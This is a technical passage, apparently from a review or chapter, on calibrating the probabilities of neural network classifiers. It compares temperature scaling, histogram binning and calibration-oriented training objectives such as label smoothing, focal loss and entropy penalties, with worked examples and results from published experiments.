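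As a simplified case, suppose 100 classes come in 50 pairs, one of which is A and B. Half of A's inputs are unlike those of any other class, and the other half are indistinguishable from half of B's. The network has memorised its training labels, so in the overlap it confidently outputs A or B depending on which training example is nearest. When it outputs A, the true label is A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. But the logits of the other 99 classes are all equally low, so the output doesn't indicate that B is the likely alternative. The best temperature gives A a probability of 0.75 and spreads the remaining 0.25 evenly over the other classes, which leaves 0.0025 for B. The log loss is 1.71, compared with 0.35 for a classifier that outputs the true probabilities. With 1,000 classes, the loss after temperature scaling rises to 2.29.

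The theorem is about many classes. With only two, the problem goes away because the remaining 0.25 must all go to B.

Chidambaram and Ge also ran experiments, but these are less convincing than the theorem. They trained a 50-layer image network without weight decay or data augmentation until it fitted the training data, and set aside 10% of the data to fit a temperature. On artificial data with two heavily overlapping classes, the log loss after scaling was 3.73 in one setting and 4.30 in another. But a very large temperature moves every predicted probability in a two-class network close to 0.5, which gives a log loss of about $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so the fitted temperatures were far from optimal.

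The image results have the same problem. On CIFAR-100 without added label noise, the log loss after scaling was 5.50, which is worse than the $\ln 100 = 4.61$ from uniform guessing. Across three image datasets and three noise levels, temperature scaling always lowered the loss by 8% to 10%, however overconfident the network was, which suggests that the search for $T$ stopped close to where it started. The code followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, one of those that the early-stopping paper matched or beat with its bisection search. The experiments show that mixup, which trains on blends of examples, gave much better probabilities than ordinary training, but not how well a properly fitted temperature would have done.

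The theorem doesn't depend on those experiments, but it covers only a single temperature, so an obvious response is to use a richer map. Vector scaling wouldn't help in the example with 50 pairs, because it computes B's corrected logit from B's own logit, which is as low as every other class's except A's. Matrix scaling would help, because it can raise B's logit whenever A's is high. It can learn to output 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which lowers the log loss from 1.71 to 0.56. The loss of 0.56 doesn't grow with the number of classes.

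That leaves a gap of 0.21 to the ideal 0.35. No map can close it, because the network gives the same output to A's distinctive inputs, whose class is certain, and to the ambiguous ones, which are 50/50. This gap is refinement error, so a richer map would repair only most of the damage in this example.

The map also has to use held-out data to learn which classes are paired. With 5,000 examples, the network predicts each class about 50 times, and about 12 of those examples have the partner's label. That is probably enough to identify the partner if a penalty like the one in structured matrix scaling keeps the thousands of irrelevant weights near zero. With 1,000 classes, the same 5,000 examples would include about one such example per class.

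## What a held-out split and a training set can reveal about confidence

Every map in the previous section gets its settings from held-out labels. The training set usually has many more labels, and using them would avoid setting examples aside. Whether they can replace held-out labels depends on what each strategy assumes about its data.

### The assumptions behind each strategy

Recalibration assumes that the network's weights don't depend on the held-out examples, and that these examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Under these assumptions, the average loss of any given correction on the held-out split is an unbiased estimate of its loss in use, so the main danger is the sampling error discussed above. If the distribution changes after the fit, the estimate can be wrong, and a later section covers how much this matters.

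Calibration fine-tuning assumes that if the objective brings confidence in line with accuracy on the training set, the two will also agree on new inputs. This is a stronger assumption than recalibration on a held-out split requires, because the weights have already adapted to the labels that the objective uses to measure accuracy. Like recalibration, fine-tuning needs its data, here the training set, to resemble the data the classifier will be used on.

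### The argument against training data

The case against calibrating on training data has four steps:

1. A large network trained for many epochs classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.
2. Its high confidence on those examples therefore already looks justified.
3. A calibration objective computed on them has little to correct.
4. On new inputs the network is right less often, and the training data don't show how much less.

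The two-class model from earlier, with a margin of 4 and a confidence of 0.982 on every input, illustrates all four. Suppose it is right on every training example and on 90% of new inputs. On the training set, its accuracy is 1 and its confidence is 0.982, so it looks slightly *under*confident. Its training log loss at temperature $T$ is $\ln(1+e^{-4/T})$, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as $T$ goes to zero.

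| $T$ | Confidence | Training log loss | Training ECE | New-data log loss | New-data ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1.600 | 0.100 |

These temperatures rank in exactly the wrong order on the training data, so fitting $T$ there makes the model more overconfident than it was without correction.

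The argument also holds when training accuracy is below 100%. As before, the best temperature makes the confidence equal to the accuracy on the data used for the fit. If the model were right on 99% of its training examples, the fitted $T$ would be 0.87, the confidence 0.99 and the ECE on new data 0.09. This error is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on new data, so a temperature fitted on training data would be fine for a network that is equally accurate on both.

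### The calibration generalisation gap

Real networks give many different confidences, so whether they behave like this is an empirical question. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, start from an inequality that always holds:

$$\text{Test ECE} \le \text{Train ECE} + |\text{Test ECE} - \text{Train ECE}|$$

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. Two claims have been made about networks trained with log loss. The first is that training ECE is close to zero, even while the network still misclassifies many training examples. The second is that the calibration gap is no larger than the gap between test error and training error. If both are true, a network with about the same error rate on training and test data must be well calibrated on new data.

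Testing this required varying how much a network repeats its training examples without changing anything else. The experiments used CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, the networks had to tell cars from trucks. Some trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. Others trained equally long but got fresh images in every epoch, making a single pass over a million images. None of the networks used pretraining or data augmentation.

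Early in training on the fixed 10,000 images, a small vision transformer had an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test data, although its test error was above 20%. After about 1,000 batches, the test error continued to fall but the test ECE began to rise. By batch 4,032, the training error and training ECE were approaching zero, while the test ECE was close to the test error. This is the limit in the bottom row of the table above. When every confidence is near 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is the error rate.

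When every epoch used fresh images, the calibration gap ended near zero, and the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on fixed samples of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose roughly in line with the test error. The calibration gap stayed at or below the error gap throughout training for several architecture families, including ResNets, vision transformers and AlexNet. Carrell and colleagues found similar trends with all ten classes and 25,000 images.

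The fresh-image comparison is the strongest part of this evidence, because the two groups differ only in whether images repeat. The upper limit is informative mainly for networks that still make training errors. If a network has no training error, no training ECE, and too much confidence everywhere on test data, its test ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the test ECE can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, which is the test error. Carrell and colleagues present both claims as informal regularities and say that neither is true universally.

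A proof by Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, explains why the training ECE must vanish at the end of long training. Let $m_i$ be the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit on training example $i$, and let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m_i}$. Once a network with $K$ classes gets every training example right,

$$\frac{Q}{K} \le \text{Train ECE} \le (K-1)\,Q$$

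In the running example, $Q = e^{-4} = 0.0183$, so the training ECE must lie between 0.009 and 0.018, and it is at the upper end. Larger margins lower the log loss, so $Q$ keeps shrinking during training, and the ECE shrinks with it.

The upper limit also holds on new data, but it is uninformative there. On a misclassified input the margin is negative, so $e^{-m}$ is large. With 10% of new inputs at a margin of −4, $Q$ is about 5.5, while an ECE can never exceed 1. Training doesn't push these margins up, because it doesn't use their labels. In an extreme case, Morosini and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimiser (a rule for updating weights), and the training ECE fell almost to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

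### Where the argument is weaker

Some networks are miscalibrated on their own training data. Morosini and colleagues found that training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training, and later fell, so a calibration objective may have something to correct if training stops in the middle phase. When they trained with squared error instead of log loss, training ECE rose and stayed high because the networks were systematically underconfident.

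Differentially private training is another exception. It adds noise and limits the influence of any single example, which guarantees that the model can't behave very differently on training data and new data. *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (2022) nevertheless reports substantial miscalibration in models trained this way, even those built on strong pretrained backbones. A small generalisation gap gives good calibration only if the training ECE is also small, so the training data should in principle reveal the miscalibration in such a model. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee could replace a held-out split, but it finds that ordinary recalibration on held-out data works very well.

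When confidence matches accuracy on the training set, little is left to correct only for objectives that measure the mismatch between the two. Label smoothing lowers confidence regardless of training accuracy. Morosini and colleagues propose an objective that encourages large margins on both the training images and slightly altered versions of them. A 20-layer ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a test ECE of 0.019 with Muon, compared with 0.065 for ordinary training, and accuracy rose slightly. So an objective computed on the training set can improve calibration on new data. But the training labels don't show how overconfident the network will be on new data, so the strength of the penalty is in effect a guess about it. Morosini and colleagues fixed the strength in advance, but they still used a validation set to choose which training step to report.

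### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that is sometimes taken to mean that good training makes a held-out split unnecessary. The result is closely related to the theorem of Berta and colleagues that calibration error is the loss that the best possible correction would remove. The paper begins with the same idea for two classes. A predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function $\kappa$ applied to its output lowers its expected loss, for any strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true probabilities minimise).

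If $f$ is calibrated, the event happens with frequency $v$ among inputs with output $v$, so reporting $v$ already gives the lowest expected loss. If $f$ isn't calibrated, replacing each output with the event's actual frequency among inputs with that output lowers the expected loss.

This version allows any function at all, including ones that jump wildly between 0.90 and 0.91, which a network could hardly compute. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle corrections, where the adjustment $\kappa(v) - v$ changes no faster than $v$ itself. They call the largest drop in squared error from such a correction the post-processing gap, or pGap. They compare this with the smooth calibration error,

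$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that also change no faster than their input. The smooth calibration error needs no bins, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Their main theorem is

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

If the classifier in the running example predicts each class half the time, its outputs for class 1 are 0.982 and 0.018, where the true frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1. The best gentle correction moves each output by 0.082 to match its true frequency, which lowers the squared error by $0.082^2 = 0.0067$. The smooth calibration error is 0.040, and this drop is within the range of 0.0016 to 0.079 that the theorem gives for that error.

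The theorem may explain why some large networks are calibrated without any correction. A few extra layers can represent a gentle correction. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, training would probably have found it already, so a thoroughly trained network should have a small pGap. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is a heuristic. It fails for simpler models such as logistic regression, which can't represent the correction in their parameters.

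The theorem's expectations are averages over the true distribution of inputs and labels. Błasiok and colleagues set generalisation aside and assume that training minimises the loss on that distribution directly. They consider this reasonable when there is plenty of data, as when a language model sees its training text only once. If the averages are over a training sample instead, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees calibration only on that sample. As $T$ goes to zero, the running example reaches a state where no correction can lower its training loss, but its ECE on new data is 0.1.

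Unlike the training set, a held-out split gives a fair estimate of the loss on the true distribution. Fitting a temperature to it therefore also tests for the easy improvements that the theorem is about, but only those that come from dividing the logits by a single constant.

The two kinds of average come closer together as the training set grows. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) found that, for a two-layer network on artificial data, the gap in smooth calibration error between training and test data shrank steadily with more training examples. Longer training widened the gap in log loss but not clearly the gap in smooth calibration error, so the harm to calibration that Carrell and colleagues observed from repeated passes over the data doesn't always occur. However, their data and network were far more complex.

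### When the held-out split isn't really held out

Held-out examples can influence the network without anyone training on them, for example when the training set contains near-duplicates of them. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set. A validation split from the same collection probably has near-duplicates there too.

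In the running example, if the network is right on every duplicate and on 90% of the other held-out examples, a split with 10% duplicates has an accuracy of 0.91. The fitted temperature is then 1.73 instead of 1.82, which gives an ECE of 0.01 on new inputs. Chance alone causes about the same small error in temperature with 1,000 clean examples. Even if duplicates made up half the split, the temperature would be 1.36 and most of the benefit would remain. This calculation ignores the possibility that the network also has larger margins on duplicates.

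Experiments on accuracy suggest the same. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a study of large pretrained image networks, removed near-duplicates from its test sets and found that this barely changed the results. The study didn't measure calibration.

Reusing the held-out data is a more common problem. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, note that the calibration data are usually the same as the validation data, which practitioners also use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Berta and colleagues also used their calibration data to choose among 30 configurations in their tabular experiments.

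The candidate that scores best on a split is chosen partly by chance, so its accuracy on that split tends to be too high. With 20 equally good and unrelated networks, each right 90% of the time, the best score on 1,000 examples would be about 91.8% on average. A temperature fitted to the same examples would leave an ECE of about 0.018 on new data and add 0.002 to the log loss. A single network makes similar mistakes from one epoch to the next, so the effect of early stopping should be smaller.

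*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) examined this kind of reuse. It used the same 5% of the data to decide when to stop training an ensemble of networks with averaged predictions and then to fit a temperature. The temperature gave no significant or consistent improvement, which the paper attributes to the ensembles already being well regularised. Early stopping may also have removed most of the overconfidence before the fit. Without a comparison on a fresh split, the experiment can't show whether reuse weakened the correction.

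*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a broader survey, supports the view that selection matters more than fitting a small correction, but only for AUC. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The survey compared clean and leaky procedures on 2,047 datasets. Fitting a calibrator or a similar preprocessing step on all the data, including the test examples, barely changed the measured AUC, while using the held-out data to choose models, settings or random seeds inflated it by 0.013 to 0.045. The result for calibrators was almost guaranteed, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores and a correction that keeps the order can't change it. It is therefore little evidence about how much the same leakage would distort ECE or log loss.

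### What theory guarantees for binning

Histogram binning comes with a guarantee for any classifier and any data distribution, however badly the classifier is calibrated. Suppose $n$ held-out examples fill $B$ bins equally. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of class 1 among $m$ independent labels differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Adding this up over the bins and setting the total equal to $\alpha$ gives

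$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every bin's output is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency.

The difficulty is that the same examples also determine where the bin edges go, so their labels might not be independent within each bin. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) avoided this by placing the edges with one part of the split and measuring frequencies with the other. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that the division is unnecessary. Once the edges are known, the examples between two of them behave like fresh independent draws. (The formula above leaves out the few examples that sit exactly on the edges. Including them adds at most $1/\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ to the error.)

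The saving is large. With ten bins, the divided version needed about 17,500 examples to guarantee that a new input's probability is within 0.1 of the true frequency, with 90% probability. Gupta and Ramdas need about 1,500 for the same guarantee, and about 2,900 for all ten bins to be within 0.1 at once. On a dataset of credit card defaults, their method reached the easier target with only 500 examples, while the divided version took 1,000. They suggest the following numbers of bins for $\alpha = 0.1$:

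| Held-out examples | Bins | Guaranteed error in every bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | At most 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 10 | At most 0.08 |
| 20,000 | 22 | At most 0.06 |

These guarantees are weak compared with the errors that need correcting. The running example has an ECE of 0.082, so with 5,000 examples the guaranteed bound on the error is about as large as the original error, though the actual error would usually be much smaller. The guarantees also don't cover refinement. One bin and about 150 examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, but the classifier then gives every input the same probability.

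As with recalibration in general, the classifier must be fixed without using the held-out examples, which must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs. The same split can safely be used both to set the bin edges and to estimate the frequency in each bin. The network's training examples are not a safe substitute because their labels helped determine the scores.

Temperature scaling has no guarantee of this kind. Gupta and others showed that a guarantee can hold for every distribution only if the method has a limited set of possible outputs, and temperature scaling can output any probability. It can therefore fail on some distributions, however many held-out examples there are. On typical data, though, its one-parameter correction often does well.

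More data is needed when there are more than two classes. Gupta and Ramdas extended the method to top-label calibration, which requires the confidence to be right for each predicted class separately. If every bin holds at least $k$ examples, the expected ECE is at most $\sqrt{1/(2k)}$, which is 0.1 for 50 examples and 0.05 for 200. On CIFAR-100, their 5,000 held-out examples left about 50 per predicted class, before binning, and the method raised the top-label ECE of a 50-layer ResNet from 0.118 to 0.143. On CIFAR-10, with ten times as many examples per class, the method lowered the ECE from 0.025 to 0.020.

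A guarantee for binning on the training set also exists, but it depends on how much the network has memorised. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, proved for two classes that the expected calibration error after such a fit is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2(I + B\ln 2)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of training examples. To define $I$, they imagine $n$ pairs of examples, with one of each pair chosen at random for training. $I$ measures how much the network's predictions reveal about which ones were chosen. If they reveal nothing, ten bins and 20,000 training examples guarantee an error of at most 0.053, and the size of the training set is a real advantage. If they reveal every choice, $I$ equals $n \ln 2$ and the limit is about 2.4, which is useless for an error that can't exceed 1. Most networks should fall between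 these extremes, and in their own small experiments reuse of the training data gave a lower error in three comparisons out of four.

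## Fine-tuning the whole network for calibration

Calibration fine-tuning works by giving the network a different loss to minimise. For an example with true class $y$, the ordinary log loss $-\ln p_y$ has this derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$:

$$p_k - \mathbf{1}[y=k]$$

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to the loss's derivative, so it always raises the logit of the true class, because $p_y$ is always below 1. Backpropagation carries these derivatives to every weight, and the weights can enlarge a margin in two ways. Larger weights in the last layer multiply all the logits by about the same factor, which has the same effect as a lower temperature. Changes in the backbone can enlarge the margin on some inputs and not on others. A loss with a different derivative can therefore lower confidence on selected inputs only, which a single temperature can't do.

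Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed a 50-layer ResNet through 350 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, the test log loss rose sharply. The whole increase came from misclassified images, on which the network became increasingly confident in its wrong answers, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

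### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces the 0/1 training targets with

$$t_k = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[y=k] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The derivative becomes $p_k - t_k$, which is zero when the network outputs exactly these targets. The logit of the labelled class then exceeds every other logit by $\ln(0.91/0.01) = \ln 91 \approx 4.5$. If the margin grows beyond this, the derivative changes sign and training reduces the margin, whereas ordinary labels set no limit on it.

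Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing reduced ECE. It fell from 0.150 to 0.024 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with smoothing parameter $\alpha = 0.05$, and from 0.071 to 0.035 for an ImageNet network with $\alpha = 0.1$. On a translation task, ECE fell from 0.056 to 0.019, but log loss got worse.

They also found that, as a side effect, label smoothing removes most of the information about which other classes an image resembles. The smoothed targets are the same for all the wrong classes, so training pushes the wrong logits towards one common value. Plots of the features showed each class collapsing into a tight cluster. Equal wrong logits were also the reason temperature scaling failed in the earlier example of overlapping classes.

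### The entropy penalty

The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes and zero when it puts everything on one. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of it from the log loss:

$$-\ln p_y - \beta H(p)$$

The derivative of $H$ with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k(-\ln p_k - H)$. With two classes, let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the probability of the labelled class at margin $m$. The derivative of the whole loss with respect to the margin is then

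$$(1-p)(\beta m p - 1)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is zero when $mp = 1/\beta$, where $p$ is the confidence. For $\beta = 0.5$ this gives a margin of about 2.2 and a confidence of 0.90, so the penalty limits the margin much as label smoothing does.

Label smoothing amounts to penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the network's output, and the entropy penalty uses the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. As a result, label smoothing's penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, while the entropy penalty never exceeds $\beta \ln K$. Pereyra and colleagues also tried a version of the entropy penalty that applies only once the entropy falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't slow down early training.

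### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network gets an example right:

$$-(1-p_y)^\gamma \ln p_y$$

Mukhoti and colleagues proved that its gradient in the last layer equals the gradient of log loss times

$$g(p_y) = (1-p_y)^\gamma - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \ln p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.29 when the true class has a probability of 0.1, about 1 at 0.25, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. The network learns slightly faster than usual from examples it gets badly wrong and almost stops learning from those it already gets right with high confidence. Because $g$ stays positive, the loss slows the growth of margins but never caps them or pushes them down.

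There is also a link to the entropy penalty. For $\gamma \ge 1$, $(1-p)^\gamma$ is at least $1 - \gamma p$, so the focal loss is at least

$$-\ln p_y - \gamma\,(-p_y \ln p_y)$$

The term in brackets is the true class's share of the entropy, so minimising focal loss also lowers a log loss with a partial entropy penalty of strength $\gamma$.

### Objectives with the wrong optimum

Label smoothing is not a proper scoring rule. Take ten classes, $\alpha = 0.1$, and inputs that belong to class 1 with probability 0.9. The target for class 1 is 0.91 in 90% of cases and 0.01 in the rest, and the best output is the average target:

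$$0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.82$$

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the network would output 0.82 where the truth is 0.9.

Focal loss has the same property. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that it isn't strictly proper for any $\gamma > 0$, although its optimum always picks the most probable class. Whenever the optimal confidence is between 0.5 and 1, it is lower than the true probability. When there are very many classes and $\gamma$ is small, the optimal confidence can also be too high.

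The optimal outputs for two classes follow from the formulas above:

| Objective | Label is certain | True probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Entropy penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ | 1.00 | 0.65 |

This bias can be useful because it works against the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. At the right strength the two errors cancel.

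The running example shows how precise the cancellation has to be. Suppose the two-class model fits all its smoothed training labels exactly, has the same margin on new inputs, and classifies 90% of those inputs correctly. Its confidence is then $1 - \alpha/2$.

| $\alpha$ | Confidence | ECE on new data | Log loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.346 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.325 |
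| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.362 |

The best $\alpha$ is exactly twice the error rate on new data, so someone has to choose it on held-out data or guess it.

Experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues fit this account well. On CIFAR-10, the value of $\gamma$ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. When they cut the training data to a tenth, the best value for the 110-layer network rose to 3. A larger network or a smaller dataset means more overfitting, so there is more overconfidence to cancel. On most of 30 further datasets, log loss gave better results than focal loss. They also derived a formula that converts the optimal focal-loss outputs back into true probabilities. It helped on SVHN, which has more data, but made the ECE worse for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where the underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of overfitting.

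Mukhoti and colleagues trained many networks with the same settings across datasets, and their ECE varied accordingly:

| Dataset and network | Log loss | Label smoothing, 0.05 | Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.019 |
| Newsgroup posts, CNN | 0.179 | 0.048 | 0.087 |
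| Film review sentiment, Tree-LSTM | 0.074 | 0.048 | 0.161 |

Label smoothing seems to have had no effect on Tiny-ImageNet because it turned an overconfident network into an equally underconfident one. The best temperature was 1.4 without smoothing and 0.7 with it. Focal loss overshot in the same way on film reviews, where the best temperature was 0.5. Mukhoti and colleagues also proposed setting $\gamma$ for each example by a rule that needs no tuning: 5 if the true class has a probability below 0.2, and 3 otherwise. This rule did about as well as a fixed $\gamma$ of 3 on the images, but its ECE on film reviews was 0.092, still worse than plain log loss.

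Pereyra and colleagues tuned the weight of the entropy penalty, $\beta$, on held-out data and chose 0.1 for CIFAR-10, 1.0 for handwritten digits, 2.0 for predicting words and 2.5 for translation. They tuned for accuracy and similar measures, so these values may not be the best for calibration. But the values vary 25-fold, so copying a setting from another task is risky.

### Penalties on calibration error itself

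Another approach is to add the calibration error to the training loss. One argument for this is that log loss and ECE can move in opposite directions. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) fitted a small correction to a frozen ImageNet network. Between epochs 30 and 80, log loss fell by 15% while ECE rose by 8%.

Gradient descent can't use the ordinary ECE, for two reasons. The error jumps when a confidence crosses a bin edge. Accuracy is also a step function, because a small change in the logits usually leaves the predicted class the same and occasionally flips it. Three methods deal with these problems differently.

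**MMCE**, the maximum mean calibration error, drops the bins and compares predictions in pairs. Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$ and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,e^{-|r_i - r_j|/\phi}$$

The exponential is a kernel, a weight that is 1 for equal confidences and decreases smoothly as they move apart. Errors of opposite sign cancel if the confidences are close, as they would inside a bin. For example, a correct prediction with confidence 0.92 and a wrong one with confidence 0.98 have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.45. With $\phi = 0.4$, their MMCE is 0.456. Correctness is a constant in the formula, so the gradient flows only through the confidences.

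**Soft-binned ECE** keeps the bins but lets each prediction belong to several at once. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the share of a prediction with confidence $c$ that goes to the bin with centre $b_j$:

$$u_j(c) = \frac{e^{-(c-b_j)^2/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-(c-b_l)^2/\tau}}$$

With ten bins and $\tau = 0.001$, a confidence of 0.90 counts half in the top bin and half in the bin below. At 0.91 the split is 88% to 12%, so the shares change smoothly with confidence. The loss is the usual ECE formula, with each bin's size, accuracy and average confidence weighted by these shares. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it becomes the ordinary ECE.

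**Meta-calibration**, by Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2021), in *Meta-Calibration*, also smooths the accuracy. The rank of the true class among the logits is approximately

$$R = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y}\sigma\bigl(\tau(z_j - z_y)\bigr)$$

for a large $\tau$, and the soft accuracy is $\max(0, 2-R)$. If the true class leads clearly, $R$ is 1 and the accuracy is 1. If one class is clearly ahead of it, $R$ is 2 and the accuracy is 0. A tie for first place gives 0.5.

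Each of these methods adds its own settings. *ESD* (2023), which proposes a penalty without such settings, notes that MMCE needs a kernel width and soft-binned ECE needs a number of bins and a softness. All of them also need a weight relative to the log loss, because useless constant predictions can minimize calibration error as well as good predictions can.

Calibration penalties such as the MMCE also get little information about calibration from the training set. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, so that every $c_i$ is 1, the MMCE can reach zero only if every confidence rises to 1. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, the MMCE penalty barely changed the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 (0.046, against 0.044 with log loss alone) and reduced it only modestly on CIFAR-100, from 0.175 to 0.153.

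Bohdal and colleagues expected this problem and therefore never apply their penalty to the training data. They train the weights with log loss and label smoothing, and use the differentiable ECE only to adjust the smoothing strength. Each round has three steps:

1. Update the weights on a training batch with the current smoothing strength.
2. Compute the differentiable ECE on a batch of held-out examples.
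3. Work out how that ECE depends on the smoothing strength through the update in step 1, and adjust the strength to lower it.

This automates the search for the right amount of underconfidence, and it can tune a separate strength for each class. In the grid from the first section, the method combines two cells. It fits millions of weights on 80% of the labelled images and fits only one number, or one per class, on a held-out 10%. (Another 10% served to choose the best epoch.)

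For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.042 for log loss and 0.036 for a fixed smoothing of 0.05. However, training with the Brier score instead of log loss gave 0.012 without a second loop.

### Margins and curvature during training

Most of this work compares networks after training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini and colleagues tracked calibration during training and related it to sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the loss's second derivatives. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using five optimisers with four learning rates each.

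On the training data, ECE and sharpness rose, peaked and fell at about the same time. On test data, the relationship depended on the optimiser. The table gives the average correlation between ECE and sharpness during training.

| Optimiser | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
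| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

They argue that this happens because ECE and sharpness both depend on the margins. The previous section introduced $Q$, the average of $e^{-m}$ over the examples, and its bounds on ECE. Morosini and colleagues proved that sharpness has a similar upper bound, $2C^2(K-1)Q$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. As $Q$ shrinks on the training data, both quantities shrink with it. On test data $Q$ stays large, so the bounds no longer force the two to move together.

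Morosini and colleagues then asked whether a flatter loss surface causes better calibration. SAM looks for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much. It kept sharpness lower, but its training ECE peaked about as high as in ordinary training. Muon evens out the size of the updates in different directions, and BulkSGD removes the steepest directions. Both had much lower peaks in training ECE, although BulkSGD was too unstable for practical use. They conclude that the path training takes through the loss surface matters more than the flatness of the end point.

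That conclusion applies only to training ECE. In the previous section's experiment with a 20-layer ResNet, the ranking was reversed on test data. With log loss, SAM's test ECE was less than a third of Muon's.

The margin objective that they tested there, which they call CalMO, is

$$-\ln p_y(x) + \lambda_r D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\bigr) + \lambda_s \lVert\nabla_x m\rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ is the image $x$ with tiny changes chosen to raise the loss. The second term penalises outputs that differ between $x$ and $x'$, and the third penalises margins that change quickly as the image changes. The idea is that a large margin won't carry over to similar test images if it shrinks sharply under small changes to the image. The test ECE, averaged over three runs, was as follows.

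| Optimiser | Log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
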